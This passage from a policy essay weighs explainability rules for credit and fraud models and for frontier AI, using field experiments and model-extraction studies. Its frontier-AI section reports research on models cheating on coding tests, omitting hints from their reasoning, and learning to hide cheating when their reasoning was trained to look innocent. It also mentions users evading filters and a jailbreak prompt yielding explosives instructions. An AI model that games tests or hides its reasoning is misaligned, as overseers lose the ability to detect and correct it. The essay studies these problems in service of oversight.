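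The software writes an explanation by taking the rule that the applicant met and adding a few other conditions that she also meets, chosen so that the whole description fits as few people in the lender's data as possible. A solver can take several seconds to find the best combination. A quicker method, which repeatedly adds the condition that excludes the most remaining people, usually takes less than a tenth of a second. If an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the lender reuses it and reveals nothing new.

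Zhong and colleagues tested this on the FICO home-equity data, a German credit file and a loan-approval dataset. Each simulated attacker could submit 2,000 made-up applications and knew how common each value of each variable was, but not how the variables were related. The attackers chose their applications in three ways and used the answers and explanations to train a copy of the model. The researchers measured how often the copy disagreed with the real model.

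On the FICO and German data, the copies were usually worse when the lender gave the narrow explanations than when it quoted its real rules or padded them with random conditions. This was still true after 2,000 queries. Sometimes the narrow explanations helped the attacker no more than no explanation. The protection was less clear on the loan-approval data.

LIME gave the least accurate explanations. Zhong and colleagues checked how often each method's explanations for refusals also fitted people in the test data whom the model had not refused. LIME's false positive rates were 19.78% on the FICO data, 15.71% on the German data and 3.33% on the loan data, while every method based on the model's real rules had a rate of zero. LIME's errors also misled the attackers, so in some tests LIME protected the model slightly better after about 1,000 queries.

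The narrow explanations may not satisfy the law, however. In the example, the model doesn't consider age, so an applicant who reads the explanation might expect to qualify when she turns 21. Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could split its rule in two, for people aged 20 or under and for everyone older. No decision would change, and the explanation would then match a real rule. But American lenders must name the factors they actually scored, and a regulator might not accept a factor added only to hide the lender's rule. The method also allows a lender to give one reason when several apply, with a notice that there may be others, but under Regulation B a lender can't omit a principal reason. The problem is clearer under the European approach, because being older would not have changed the result.

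The experiments also don't compare this method with a black box explained by SHAP. Zhong and colleagues left SHAP out because it lists which variables mattered but doesn't show how the model combined them. The missing detail may make SHAP less useful to an attacker, but it also makes it less informative to the applicant.

Explanations can help the defender too. *Explaining to defend*, a University of Twente paper on peer-to-peer lending, proposes a defence for neural networks that uses SHAP to counter manipulated applications. A lender could do this without showing the explanations to anyone outside the firm.

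### What simulated attackers leave out

Most attack experiments leave out money. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that standard tests restrict attackers to small or inconspicuous changes, when they should account for what a change costs the attacker and what he gains from it. Suppose a thief pays €20 for each stolen card, uses it once and gets €60 if the payment goes through. Against a model that passes 24% of his payments, he loses an average of €5.60 per card, and against one that passes 80%, he makes €28. The bank can stop him with a model he sometimes beats, as long as it makes the fraud unprofitable.

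Attackers also have a limited number of tries. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a thief has few cards, that the bank may block a card after a failed attempt, and that every test is a real payment. In their simulation with full control over synthetic payments, only 15% of the first 300 frauds beat the random forest, but the average over 4,000 was 75%. A small gang might run out of cards before it learned enough to beat the model. Few people could submit 2,000 loan applications without the lender noticing.

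Lenders can detect manipulation outside the model by asking for payslips or checking an applicant's debts with a credit bureau. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't capture such checks or the incentives of real borrowers. Banks also retrain their models, so an attack that works once may fail later.

Some omissions cause the simulations to overstate the bank's chances. Many standard attacks keep changes small enough to escape human notice, but Lunghi and colleagues note that investigators see only the few payments that look most suspicious. A thief can therefore invent a payment from scratch, as long as it passes the automatic checks.

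## Field evidence: what people did when they learned the rule

In simulations, people game a rule however the researcher programs them to. Evidence about how real people respond is much scarcer. One experiment randomly varied how much of a rule people could see, and in a few other cases people learned something about a rule already in use. Disclosure made predictions worse in some of these cases, but how much worse depended heavily on which inputs the rule used and who supplied them.

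### An experiment in Kenya

Many Kenyan lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an experiment that imitated these lenders, run around the time when an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so their app paid people for resembling a certain type of person instead. The app ran on the phones of 1,557 adults in Nairobi and recorded more than 1,000 details of their phone use, including calls, texts, apps and battery level.

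Each week the app set every participant a challenge. In control weeks it paid a flat amount, so the researchers could see how people normally used their phones. In other weeks it paid for one behaviour at a randomly drawn rate, for example three shillings (about three US cents) for each evening text. This let the researchers measure how easily people could change each behaviour. In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner.

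The guess came from a weighted sum of at most three behaviours. Some participants learned only the goal and the maximum reward. Others also saw the formula in plain language, along with a calculator whose sliders showed what any number of calls or texts would earn. Once someone had seen the formula for a goal, the app never gave them a secret challenge for that goal.

People who saw the formula changed their behaviour in the direction it rewarded about 75% of the time, though most of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who were told only to "look like a high earner", the figure was 38.5%, so knowing the goal didn't help them achieve it.

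### Which behaviours people changed

The researchers calculated a cost for each behaviour from the responses, using the formula that a person's change equals the reward divided by the cost. The last column of the table applies this formula to a typical participant.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Weekly change for a reward of one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 more |
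| Call made | 0.48 | 2 more |
| Call received | 1.11 | 1 more |
| Different person who texts you | 6.04 | 0.2 more |
| Second of average call length | 3.1 million | None |

Texts are cheap to send, and participants changed their texting far more than their calling. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as those at the 10th, and the behaviours that were easiest to change also varied most between people. Theory predicts that the lender loses information to gaming in this situation.

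Björkegren and colleagues also report that complex behaviours were harder to change than simple ones. For example, they found that the variation in a person's call lengths was harder to change than the average. If this holds generally, a lender could publish a rule based on complex behaviours at little risk.

The evidence for this claim is thinner than the example suggests. The online appendix to the final article, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), lists the costs of changing more than 60 behaviours, but variation in call length is not among them. Average call length is listed, but it was one of the hardest behaviours to change. The comparison is clearer for texts, where sending one more had a cost of 0.03 and making the number sent vary a lot from weekday to weekday had a cost of 28. These figures are in different units, because the first is for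 a single text and the second is for meeting a yes-or-no condition, so they don't show that varying one's texts is 900 times harder.

The largest cost estimates also need careful interpretation. The estimation method produces higher costs when it finds little response in the data, so a cost of 3.1 million means that the researchers detected no response, but people might still be able to produce one. An American who answered a related survey suggested phoning a friend and leaving the line open all day.

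The finding is about a model's inputs, not its type. A scorecard that included "variation in call length" could still be a sum that anyone can check, but many applicants might not know what the phrase meant. In focus groups, people struggled even with decimals. One of the researchers' searches for substitute inputs excluded anything hard to describe, including measures of variation. None of the 13 inputs used in their decision rules measured variation, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a lender publishes a rule that relies on such a measure.

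### What disclosure cost

The experiment compared two kinds of rule. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful inputs, and assumed that people would keep behaving as they had in the control weeks. The robust rule used the estimated costs to allow for gaming.

For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added a little for each text received. The robust rule kept nearly the same reward for calls, reduced the deduction to 0.11 cents per text sent, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which were slightly harder to change. Based on estimates of how hard each behavior was to change, a typical participant would send 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule and three fewer under the robust one.

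The researchers judged each rule by the typical gap between what it paid people and what it should have paid them, given their true characteristics. The table averages this error over all the goals.

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

Björkegren and colleagues report a smaller figure, 9.3%, for the robust rule because they compare its error after disclosure with that of the secret *standard* rule. That is the right comparison for a lender considering a switch from a secret standard rule to a published robust one. The 11% is the increase in error from disclosing the robust rule itself. The standard errors are 5.9 percentage points for the 23% and 4.2 for the 9.3%, so both estimates are imprecise. The error figures in the table are the same in the October 2025 paper and in the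 appendix to the 2026 *American Economic Review* article.

The estimates had changed before that. The July 2023 version of Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, put the loss from disclosure at 17% for the standard rule and 6% for the robust one. The direction of the result has stayed the same across versions, though its exact size has changed.

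The 2026 appendix repeats the analysis without participants who had already spent a week earning money for the same behaviours that a later rule scored, and who may therefore have had practice in changing them. The robust rule still did better than the standard one, but disclosure no longer did any harm. The standard rule's error was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed. That difference is about as large as its uncertainty, so it is not evidence that disclosure helps. The result does show that the headline 23% is sensitive to who is in the sample.

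The 23% figure may also be too high for a typical rule. The researchers chose their goals partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed, and they acknowledge that this favours goals whose rules are easy to game. One goal was to look like someone who sends many texts, which is easy to fake. For income alone, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by only 3.6%, and with fewer than 100 observations in each group, that increase could be due to chance.

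The rules were also poor predictors to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so the best rule had an error only about 1% lower than paying everyone the same amount. A 3.6% increase in error would eliminate that advantage. Credit scores contain much more information, so the same gaming might reduce their accuracy proportionally less. A percentage change in payment error also can't be converted into a loss of AUC.

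### Planning for disclosure

Before publishing its rule, a lender that has measured how easily people can change each input can estimate how much predictive performance it would lose through disclosure. The researchers' model predicted that the disclosed robust rule would have an error of $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. It greatly overestimated the standard rule's error, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and doesn't need to predict the exact amount of gaming.

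Measuring the costs took months of paying people to change their habits, so the researchers tried a cheaper way, asking 171 people, mostly online survey workers in the US, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30), and people generally expected gaming to be easier than it was. In simulations for income, a rule built on these guesses still recovered most of the benefit. Its predicted error after disclosure was $3.64, against $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for a rule built on the measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made no difference. A lender could run a similar exercise with its own staff in an afternoon.

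Frequent retraining did worse than the robust rule. The researchers simulated a lender that kept its standard method and repeatedly refitted it to the latest behaviour. After about four rounds, the lender nearly matched the robust rule's performance, but its results then began to deteriorate. When predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than if it had never retrained.

### What the experiment leaves open about interpretable models

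Every rule in the experiment, secret or disclosed, was an interpretable weighted sum of at most three inputs, short enough to display on a cheap phone. The experiment therefore measures what a lender loses by publishing an interpretable rule, but not what it loses by using one, because no black-box model was tested for comparison. The 2023 version extended the method to decision trees, but participants in the field faced only linear rules.

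A mandate would also disclose much less than the experiment, which showed participants every weight and let them try any combination on the calculator. American refusal notices and the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested both fall between the experiment's two conditions. Their effects presumably do too, but nobody has run a trial to find out where.

The payments were realistic, averaging $3 to $4 a week when a typical Kenyan phone loan was $4.80, but other features of the setting make it hard to compare with lending. The app openly invited people to game it, and nobody had to repay anything or risked being accused of fraud, which probably encouraged gaming. But each challenge lasted only a week, so people had little time to learn from one another or buy help, while real borrowers have time for both.

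### When officials learn the formula

The clearest case from a deployed system comes from Colombia, where the government used a points score to decide which families were poor enough for social programmes. Local authorities interviewed households about things like housing and education, and families that scored below a cut-off qualified. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines how the scores changed over time.

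For the first few years, the number of families at each score changed smoothly around the cut-off. Then the government released the formula to local officials, and a sharp break appeared at the cut-off, with many more families just below it than just above. Honest interviews would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The break was larger in places where elections for mayor were closer, which suggests that some politicians were trading eligibility for votes.

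The size of the break at the cut-off understates the cheating, since it doesn't capture cases where an official lowered a family's score well below the cut-off. Even while the formula was secret, some politicians manipulated the system by timing the interviews to suit local elections. Releasing the formula let officials change just enough answers to get a family below the cut-off.

The Colombian case is weak evidence of what applicants do with an explanation, because the people who learned the formula also recorded the data. A national experiment in Indonesia, which Björkegren and colleagues cite, is more relevant. The government added questions about flat-screen televisions and phone SIM cards to its survey of poor households in some provinces and not in others. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, found that households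 in the provinces with the extra questions later reported owning fewer televisions. The effect soon faded, and television sales did not change. People seem to have underreported their televisions for a while without changing what they owned, and a lender that verifies applicants' answers would catch much of that.

Bank staff can do the same as the Colombian officials. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl, 2013) studies a bank that rated loan applicants by formula and paid its loan officers according to how much they lent. When an applicant fell just short of the cut-off, officers often re-entered the data with different values until the application passed. They didn't need to know the formula, because the bank's software showed them the result of each attempt and so gradually revealed the rule, much as in the model extraction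 experiments. Applications that had taken more attempts were more likely to end in default, so the changes weren't just corrections of mistakes.

### Buying a place on someone else's credit card

Borrowers have found at least one way to raise their American credit scores without becoming safer to lend to. A cardholder can let another person, called an authorised user, spend on the account. The account's history then usually appears in that person's credit file, although only the cardholder has to pay the bill. Parents often do this for their children. By 2007, companies were selling strangers a place on the accounts of people with long, clean records, a practice known as piggybacking.

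Borrowers could do this without seeing the scoring formula. They needed to know only that authorised-user accounts counted and that old, well-paid accounts helped a score, and both were common knowledge. *Credit Where None Is Due?* (2013), by the Federal Reserve economists Kenneth Brevoort, Robert Avery and Glenn Canner, found that piggybacking on an account in this way can raise a score substantially, above all for people with short or thin credit histories. It is much less clear how many people paid to piggyback and how many of them went on to default.

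FICO first announced that the next version of its score would ignore authorised-user accounts. That would have stopped the trade but also hurt millions of genuine users, including many married women whose credit histories came from a husband's account. Regulation B requires lenders to report such shared accounts for both spouses so that women can build a record. In 2008 FICO reversed its decision, saying the new score would count these accounts but reduce the benefit for strangers who had paid for access. The episode shows that dropping a gameable input can do harm, since this one was also informative about most of the people who had it.

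### When people learn their score

Knowing more about one's score can also lead to better behaviour. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman (2021) ran an experiment with more than 400,000 Americans who had student loans. The lender sent a randomly chosen group messages saying they could look up their FICO scores. This group then made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose. The average effects were small, as expected from a few messages that many people never acted on. In a survey, recipients were also less likely to overestimate their scores.

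Lenders want people to pay on time, so this is improvement rather than gaming. But the messages offered people their score, not the rule behind it, so the trial is weak evidence about publishing a formula. It also didn't test whether scores predicted default as well afterwards as before.

Some responses are harder to classify. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for larger digital loans among their top five reasons for saving money in their phone accounts. People who keep their savings there are safer borrowers, but if they withdraw the money once the loan arrives, the lender has learned nothing useful from the balance.

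### The gap on fraud

No comparable study shows what happens when thieves learn a bank's fraud rule. An experiment like the one in Nairobi would mean giving a working fraud model to randomly chosen criminals, which no bank would do. Firms see what happens when thieves work out a rule themselves, but they have little reason to publish it, because doing so would embarrass the firm and help other thieves. Amazon's FraudFox paper, for example, gives no figure for the company's losses on orders that thieves place just below its cut-off.

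The few cases reported in the press lack the details needed to judge them. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who spent several months studying which loans an African phone lender approved. He used 30 SIM cards to generate test data and worked out the lender's algorithm, which the lender had never disclosed. Then he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

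## What carries over to explainability rules for frontier AI

A credit or fraud model turns a few dozen or a few hundred inputs into one score. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, write essays and software and take actions on other computers. No major rule yet requires their developers to explain what the models produce or how they work internally. The evidence from credit scoring and fraud detection is of little help in estimating how much such a rule would reduce capability, but it is more useful for deciding who should receive the explanations.

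### What the rules require today

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must cover the main design choices, the reasons for them and, where applicable, the relevance of the model's parameters. The item on parameters is the closest the Act comes to requiring an explanation of how these models work internally. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

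Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, developers of the largest models should write a safety framework and a report on each model's risks. The code lists transparency into a model's written reasoning only as an example of an emerging safety measure.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

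In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. Under the Accord, companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees them all (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord creates no regulatory requirements.

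In December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

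| Rule | Binding? | What developers produce | Who sees most of it | Must they explain outputs or internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Documentation, tests, incident reports | Regulators | No |
| EU code of practice | No, but it helps show compliance | Safety framework, model reports | Regulators | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | The public | No |
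| White House Accord | No | Internal controls, audits | The company's board | No |

All four are closer to the rules on testing bank models than to a refusal notice. They are weaker than SR 11-7, which called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates. Its 2026 replacement excludes generative AI, as American Banker noted.

Duties to explain apply to frontier models through their uses. If a lender used a chatbot to judge loan applications, Regulation B would still require the lender to give each rejected applicant the accurate principal reasons. The lender could not copy the chatbot's explanation without knowing whether it was true.

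### Proposals that would go further

The most specific recent proposal concerns the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write before they answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers report five indicators of how useful these steps are for supervision. One covers whether third parties can read the reasoning, along with relevant details of the model's architecture. Two others cover whether it is in natural language and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. The last two are detection, which is how well a monitor can spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning, and uplift, which is how much the reasoning adds to what the monitor could tell without it.

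Architecture matters because some designs can do long calculations without writing anything down. The proposal also calls for an independent audit across companies, with more access than public disclosures provide, because current figures come largely from the developers. It argues that publishing the indicators would give companies a reputational reason to keep reasoning readable. It also argues that most frontier developers already agree readable reasoning is valuable and under threat.

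Cofone and Strandburg apply their case against secrecy to generative and agentic AI as well as to scoring models. By their argument, a developer would have to report its model's error rates for each social group and might also have to disclose the characteristics of its training data.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed mandatory explanations of a model's internals in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), although he wants much more research on them. He argued that the methods were too immature for anyone to say what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test their models. President Trump objects to new safety rules in general, and said when he signed the Accord that AI firms should police themselves.

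Amodei's objection is stronger because it depends on facts researchers can check. A law requiring readable models would be reasonable if those models performed nearly as well as less readable ones, as they often do in credit scoring.

### What a readable language model costs

The theory predicts that language will be harder than credit, because it is less noisy and so gives a complex model more to find.

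Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, measured how much predictive performance one interpretable design loses. Transformers combine signals by multiplying them by numbers called weights. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so each internal unit mixes signals from many others. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand stayed non-zero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

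They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text so that it matches the opening one. For each task, they froze parts of the network at their average values until they found the smallest "circuit" that could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The quotation mark circuit has nine connections. One unit detects the opening mark, another records its type, and a later step finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

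A circuit explains the model's actual calculation, so nobody has to trust a separate method such as SHAP. But Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time interpreting each of three circuits by hand, and these were chosen because they looked simple. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method cannot produce interpretable frontier models.

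*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, suggests that developers might increase size and sparsity together, because larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to interpret than smaller ones. Gao and colleagues also found this, but they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than the 175 billion weights in GPT-3, released in 2020.

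Newer work suggests the small models are even more readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the surviving weights could be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. This result doesn't reduce cost, which remains the obstacle.

Gao and colleagues would instead use sparse models as research tools. They trained some alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal states. When they changed the unit for quotation type in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. They suggest training a bridged model only on text about a narrow concern, such as deception. A regulator could ask for such a targeted explanation without requiring anyone to give up the dense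 model.

### A cheaper design that explains less

Guide Labs, an AI company, reports a much smaller loss in performance for a less ambitious kind of readability. Just before its eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, predicts a word, an extra layer rebuilds the model's internal state as a sum of three parts: labelled concepts such as "state elections", unlabelled concepts that emerged in training, and a remainder. The company labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Each part adds to or subtracts from the score of each possible word, so an analyst can read this last step much like a scorecard.

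Everything before that step remains a black box, as in the one-rule credit model that relied on another model's score. Guide Labs itself says Steerling-8B is "not a fully transparent model".

One of its measures can also flatter the result. It tracks the share of a prediction that comes from concepts:

concept contribution = (labelled + unlabelled) / (labelled + unlabelled + remainder)

Suppose the labelled concepts contribute 2 points to a word's score, the unlabelled ones 5, and the remainder 1. The concept contribution is then 7/8, or 88%, but the concepts a person has named account for only 25% of the score.

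In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs trained two types of language model with and without the extra layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Each pair differed only in the layer, so the comparison isolates its effect. The models with the layer predicted text slightly worse at every level of computing power, but the gap did not widen as the models grew. This is consistent with the layer's size, since it makes up about 89% of a model with ten million parameters but only about 4% of Steerling-8B.

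Extending the result to frontier models requires a large extrapolation. The company fitted a trend to much smaller models and used it to forecast Steerling-8B's prediction error. The full technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), gives a forecast of 2.61 and an actual error of 2.72, so the model did somewhat worse than expected. Training it took 7.6 × 10²² operations. The EU's compute threshold for systemic risk is about 130 times that amount, and California's compute threshold is about 1,300 times that amount.

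Guide Labs also compares Steerling-8B with other companies' models on seven tests, two of them in mathematics. The last column below is calculated from its published scores.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven tests | Average without the two mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
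| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The company says that Steerling-8B beats models trained with comparable computing power. It does beat LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek, but not LLaDA, which is the most similar in design because both are trained to fill in hidden words. Its lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek comes almost entirely from one set of school mathematics problems, on which it scored 44 and they scored 13 and 17. Different training data could easily explain that gap. The table therefore doesn't measure how much the readable layer reduces performance, and it compares Steerling-8B with models that were already far behind the frontier.

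A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts driving its decisions. The design partly addresses this objection, because the concepts' contributions add up to the output. But training can push other information into a labelled concept, a problem known as concept leakage, so "state elections" might become active for reasons unrelated to elections. Guide Labs tries to prevent this by replacing the model's own concept values with the correct labels during part of its training.

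A credit scorecard's whole calculation is readable with little or no loss in predictive performance. For language models, developers can currently use enormous resources to make a very small model almost fully readable, or use few resources to make only the last step of a larger one readable. A mandate for interpretable frontier models would mean very different things depending on which of these satisfied it.

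### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many frontier models write out a chain of thought before answering. It looks like an explanation, and anyone with access can read it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates three properties of this text. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text includes all the steps needed to reach the answer. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. A lender's refusal letter could likewise be clear and give reasons that fully justify the refusal without naming the factors the lender scored.

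*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' chains of thought are faithful. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting one of the answers. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates for current models may differ.

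Reasoning that often omits an influence can still be useful to a monitor. If a model can't do a harmful task without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in its text. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. For two common kinds of cheating, a second model caught 95% of cases when it read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. That 35-point difference is the uplift that companies would report under the November 2026 proposal.

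Fraud detection suggests how AI companies should report the performance of monitors that look for harmful answers. Suppose a model gives a million answers, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It catches 90 harmful answers and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Publishing only the 90% figure would make the monitor look much better than it is. Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate would be as informative here as it is for card payments.

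Keeping a model's reasoning readable involves tradeoffs that OpenAI's researchers call a monitorability tax. Baker and colleagues found that if they also rewarded the model for reasoning that looked innocent, it learned to cheat without mentioning it, so they advise developers not to train directly on the reasoning, even when that would improve the model's behaviour in the short run. A later OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes how a developer can often match the performance of a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but it takes more computing power.

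These losses look small next to a factor of 100 or more, but nobody has measured them in frontier models in a way outsiders can check. They could also grow if developers find designs that work better without readable steps.

### Who gains from an explanation

In finance, explanations help honest borrowers but may also help fraudsters. Frontier AI has at least three kinds of adversary, and explanations affect each differently.

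Users who want forbidden help, such as instructions for making a weapon, are like card thieves because they can easily reword a request without changing what they want to do. A refusal that named the phrase that triggered a filter would be as useful to them as the €500 limit was to the thieves. But most people who trigger a filter by mistake, such as a chemistry teacher, would benefit from a reason just as a refused borrower would. A developer could tell both groups which policy applied without revealing what triggered the filter. Theory suggests that this kind of partial disclosure can work, but no field trial shows how much it would help either group.

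The same explanation is useful to the developer. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a prompt that led Steerling-8B to write instructions for explosives. Staff could see which concepts had driven the output and suppress them without retraining the model, much as eBay's researchers patched a fraud model with readable rules. This is the company's own demonstration, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works or what else suppressing concepts damages.

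Detailed knowledge of a model's internals can also help outsiders exploit its weaknesses. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would cause errors, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability, so explaining one model exposed a weakness in others. That weakness was harmless, but publishing a circuit for refusing dangerous requests might not be.

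Explanations from frontier models help rivals more directly than credit explanations do, because a model's reasoning is good training material for another model. A credit refusal notice reveals the outcome for a few similar applicants, while a long chain of thought shows every step of a solution. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which governance methods are feasible, Anthropic can return the reasoning to customers, OpenAI provides only summaries, and Google shows it in one of its own tools but not through its API. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, its stated reasons for hiding the full text included competitive advantage, user experience and its own ability to monitor the model.

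That last reason can be sound. A company that showed customers the raw reasoning would be under pressure to train it to be polite and inoffensive, which would make it less useful for monitoring. But Cofone and Strandburg's warning also applies here, because a company that wants to hide embarrassing reasoning has a strong incentive to cite competition instead. An auditor who could read the full text would be able to tell whether the company was doing this, without revealing anything to rivals.

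In frontier AI, the model itself is an adversary, which has no real equivalent in finance. Unlike a scorecard, a language model writes its own explanations, and if its training rewards explanations that please readers, it will produce pleasing ones whether or not they are true. Baker and colleagues' experiment shows this on a small scale. A language model's explanations help overseers only as long as nobody trains the model on them.

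The closest financial parallel is the lender in Blattner and colleagues' model, which satisfies the regulator on whatever the explanation covers and otherwise does as it likes. This parallel suggests that regulators should be careful about what they punish. If a law fined companies whenever a model's reasoning contained something alarming, the easiest way to comply would be to train the model to leave out the alarming words. A law that instead required companies to preserve the reasoning and let auditors read it would not create that incentive.

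### Auditors or the public

The financial evidence supports explaining more to auditors than to the public. Publishing a rule in Nairobi made it less accurate, but a model can be shown to auditors without revealing it to the people it scores. This is also a reason to show auditors a frontier model's full reasoning and safeguards while showing the public less.

The public still needs some information, since auditors can be careless or too close to the firms that pay them. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish between people affected by a system, competitors and the wider public, and argue that each group needs different information. A chatbot company could publish how often its safeguards refuse harmless requests and how often they let harmful ones through, since neither rate would help anyone word a request to get past them.

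The White House Accord rightly makes auditors the audience, but the commitments so far don't specify how much they may see. An auditor who checks only that controls exist and run as described will not learn why a model behaves as it does. Banks' experience suggests that pace matters too. A developer that releases several models a year could not run each one beside its predecessor for months, as some bank examiners wanted. Regulators would do better to decide early which changes need a new audit, and to let companies patch a safeguard quickly if they test it afterwards.

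### Testing results or requiring reasons

A supervisor can judge a credit or fraud model by its results, because defaults and disputed payments eventually become known. Most of the harms that frontier AI rules target are rare, and some would be too severe to learn from after the event.

Tests before release are a weaker substitute. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. A company that tests 100,000 typical conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If users hold 100 million conversations a day, the dangerous behaviour occurs about 100 times a day. Testers can do better by focusing on the situations they fear, but they have to think of those situations first. Explanations could reveal situations they had missed. Gao and colleagues found the long-list weakness by reading the circuit, and might otherwise never have thought to test for it.

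This gives reasons a larger role than they have in finance, but people may not be able to use them. The explanations given to fraud analysts didn't measurably improve their decisions. Anyone who requires explanations of a frontier model should therefore measure whether auditors find more problems with them than without. In a fair trial, researchers would plant known faults in some models and give the explanations to half the auditors. The trial would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and it would be better evidence on whether to mandate explanations than studies of lending.

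### Exemptions for adversarial uses

The AI Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category. The evidence supports a much narrower exemption for the safeguards on frontier models, even though users attack filters as thieves attack fraud models. A developer has good reason not to tell users what triggers a filter, but no such reason to keep this from an auditor or to leave its own staff unable to understand the filter.

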